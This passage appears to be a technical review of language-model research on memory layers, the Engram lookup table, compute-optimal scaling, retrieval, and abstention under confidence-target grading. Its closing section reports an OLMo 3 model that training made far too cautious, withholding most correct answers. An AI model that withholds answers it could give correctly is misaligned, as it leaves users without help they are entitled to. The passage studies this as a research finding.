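| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
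| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 | 23.4 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 | 25.2 |
| Memory layers | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 | 26.8 |
| Memory layers | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 | 30.0 |
| Dense (Llama 2) | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 | 33.2 |

With the largest memory, the TriviaQA score nearly doubled and came close to that of Llama 2, which took ten times as much computation to train. The other two tests improved by 5 to 7 points. The mixture of experts gained nothing on TriviaQA, contrary to Jelassi and colleagues' results. Berges and colleagues trained their mixture of experts with one method of assigning tokens to experts and tested it with another, and this mismatch may have put it at a disadvantage.

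An 8-billion-parameter model with 64 billion added memory parameters scored 4.5 points higher than the dense version on TriviaQA and 1.8 points higher on Natural Questions after training on a trillion tokens. On coding, it gained 1.8 points on one test and lost 2.0 on another. Replacing more than three feed-forward layers with memory layers made models worse, so memory cannot do all of a network's computation.

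### A lookup table that helps reasoning

Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and DeepSeek (2026) obtained a result that does not fit this pattern in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Their memory module, Engram, looks up the last two or three tokens in a large table. A fixed formula turns the tokens into row numbers, so the model does not have to search. Each row holds the same values regardless of the rest of the text, so the model multiplies them by a factor between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 when they do not fit the context.

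Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same data. Each had 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active per token. One was an ordinary mixture of experts. In the other, a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 experts that each layer could choose from. A third model had a larger table, which brought it to 39.5 billion parameters.

| Test | No table | Table, same total size | Larger table |
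|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

At equal size, the table added 5.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard but only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to the table leaving more layers for reasoning. A standard model needs about six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales", and its first layers represent only the country Wales, while a table can supply the whole phrase at once. In line with this, the internal states at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

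The small gains in recall make sense because replacing experts with a table of the same size adds no storage. Experts can store facts too, as the phone-book experiment showed. The larger table did add storage, and the PopQA score rose by another 1.8 points. But the BIG-Bench Hard score rose by nearly as much, so the benefit was still not limited to facts.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in a trained model. The model kept 81 to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension tests, where the text contains the answer, but only 29 to 44% on factual tests. They conclude that the table is the main store of facts. But the rest of the network may have come to depend on the table to recognize names, and so could not find facts stored elsewhere without it.

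DeepSeek has since used Engram in a commercial-scale model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which has 196 billion parameters in its tables and 552 billion elsewhere. Before the final stages of training, it scored higher than the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on two coding tests (79.4 against 76.8 on HumanEval), but lower on MATH. On the factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, it scored 42.3, against 55.2 for V4-Pro and 30.1 for the 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes a module similar to Engram in a Qwen model.

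These recall scores still rise with model size. A straight line through the scores of the two older models, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts a score of 40 for 552 billion parameters, or 44 if the tables count as well. Two points are a weak basis for a line, and DeepSeek also changed the training data and other parts of the design.

### Larger models or more text

A developer with a fixed training budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text, because

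training computation ≈ 6 · parameters · tokens

With 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for the best split between parameters and training text at nine amounts of compute, using models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. The best split for factual questions had more parameters than the split that best predicted general text, while the best split for code had more training text.

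This could have been a side effect of the training data, which contained about 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied these shares at the smallest budget. Adding code shifted the best split for code toward larger models, so the mixture matters. But when the two skills had equal shares of the data, the best split for factual questions still favored larger models.

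Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. The difference was larger when they considered only Python, perhaps because small models fail to find the patterns in rarer programming languages. They did not repeat the check on data shares at larger budgets. Code is also an imperfect stand-in for rule-governed knowledge because it contains many arbitrary names.

### Looking facts up

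With retrieval, a model does not need to store a fact to answer a question about it. A program searches the web or a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model takes the answer from them. In systems such as REALM and RETRO, which Cheng and colleagues cite, the store of knowledge is separate from the network, so developers can update it without retraining the model.

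Jin and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that reading a fact from supplied text takes far fewer parameters than recalling it from training. A retrieval system also has to find the text, which their comparison did not test.

The search can fail because the question lacks the right search terms. To find the birthday of Bob's mother's boss, for example, a model must first find out who the boss is. The search may also return a bad source. Jin and colleagues counted a model as successful when it gave a made-up answer from the text, but in ordinary use such a model will repeat its source's mistakes.

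Models can also misread a good source. Cheng and colleagues gave their models inputs of about 32,000 tokens and asked for several facts planted in them. The mixture of experts found 84.2% of them, and the model with the table found 97.0%. On questions about texts of this length, they scored only 34.5% and 40.5%. These research models had much less training than commercial ones, so we can't infer much from these figures about how often the best current models misread.

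Kalai and colleagues add that searching does not help a model count letters or correct a miscalculation. In a summary for OpenAI, they also note that some questions cannot be answered, so no combination of model size, search and reasoning will bring accuracy to 100%.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

A model that can neither recall nor find an answer can still avoid an error by abstaining, but most tests give no credit for that. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. Under this grading, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

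They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer still earns one point and abstaining earns zero, but a wrong answer now costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering and should abstain. With a target of 0.5, the penalty is one point and the same model should answer.

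Some earlier tests also penalized errors, but most did not state the size of the penalty in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model can then do best on all of these tests, because how often a model should guess depends on the penalty. If the instructions state the confidence target, one model can adapt to each test. They also want developers to add such targets to the main tests of coding and reasoning, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

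### Abstaining on the right questions

Models do not yet follow stated targets well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that Kalai and colleagues tested such targets on four leading models. All four abstained more often as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than a model that always abstains.

Part of the difficulty is turning confidence into a decision. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B's confidence predicts when it will abstain. Without an explicit target, however, the model answered unless its confidence was below about 39%.

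Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions. At a target of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Telling them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with this instruction, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the size of the penalty.

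Moon also tried leaving the decision to a separate program. The model always answered and then estimated how likely its answer was to be correct. The program adjusted this estimate using questions with known answers and showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded the target. The shares below are of all questions, calculated from Moon's averages.

| Method | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given |
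|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 47% | at most 53% |
| Separate program, target 0.5 | 33% | 13% |
| Separate program, target 0.75 | 14% | 3% |
| Separate program, target 0.9 | 4% | under 1% |
| "I abstain" instruction, target 0.75 | 8% | 1% |

At a target of 0.5, the separate program removed about three quarters of the errors without adding any knowledge, but it also withheld about three in ten of the correct answers. At 0.75, it withheld about seven in ten. With the "I abstain" instruction, more than eight in ten were withheld. So many correct answers are lost because these small models don't separate their right answers from their wrong ones very well.

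Judging each answer more accurately can reduce the number of correct answers withheld. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left the open model Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a second copy to recognize the original's correct answers, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions. They compared this selector with a filter that used the original model's own estimates. On new trivia questions, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 1,000 questions, that means about 264 correct answers instead of 156, with about 45 wrong ones in both cases.

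Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to answer or abstain, but this brought no consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might do better.

Both methods worked less well on unfamiliar questions. On another set of factual questions, Terven and colleagues' selector still beat the filter but scored worse than always abstaining. Moon's program also scored worse than always abstaining, at a target of 0.75, when it was adjusted using trivia questions and tested on more obscure subjects. The same level of confidence can correspond to different accuracy on different kinds of questions, so developers may need new examples with known answers for each kind.

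Training a model to follow targets directly can make it far too cautious. Moon trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer or abstain at targets of 0.5 and 0.9. At a target of 0.75, it then withheld 94 to 95% of the correct answers that the original model was estimated to have a better than 75% chance of getting right. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to more than 90%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining, even though its training had not included that target.
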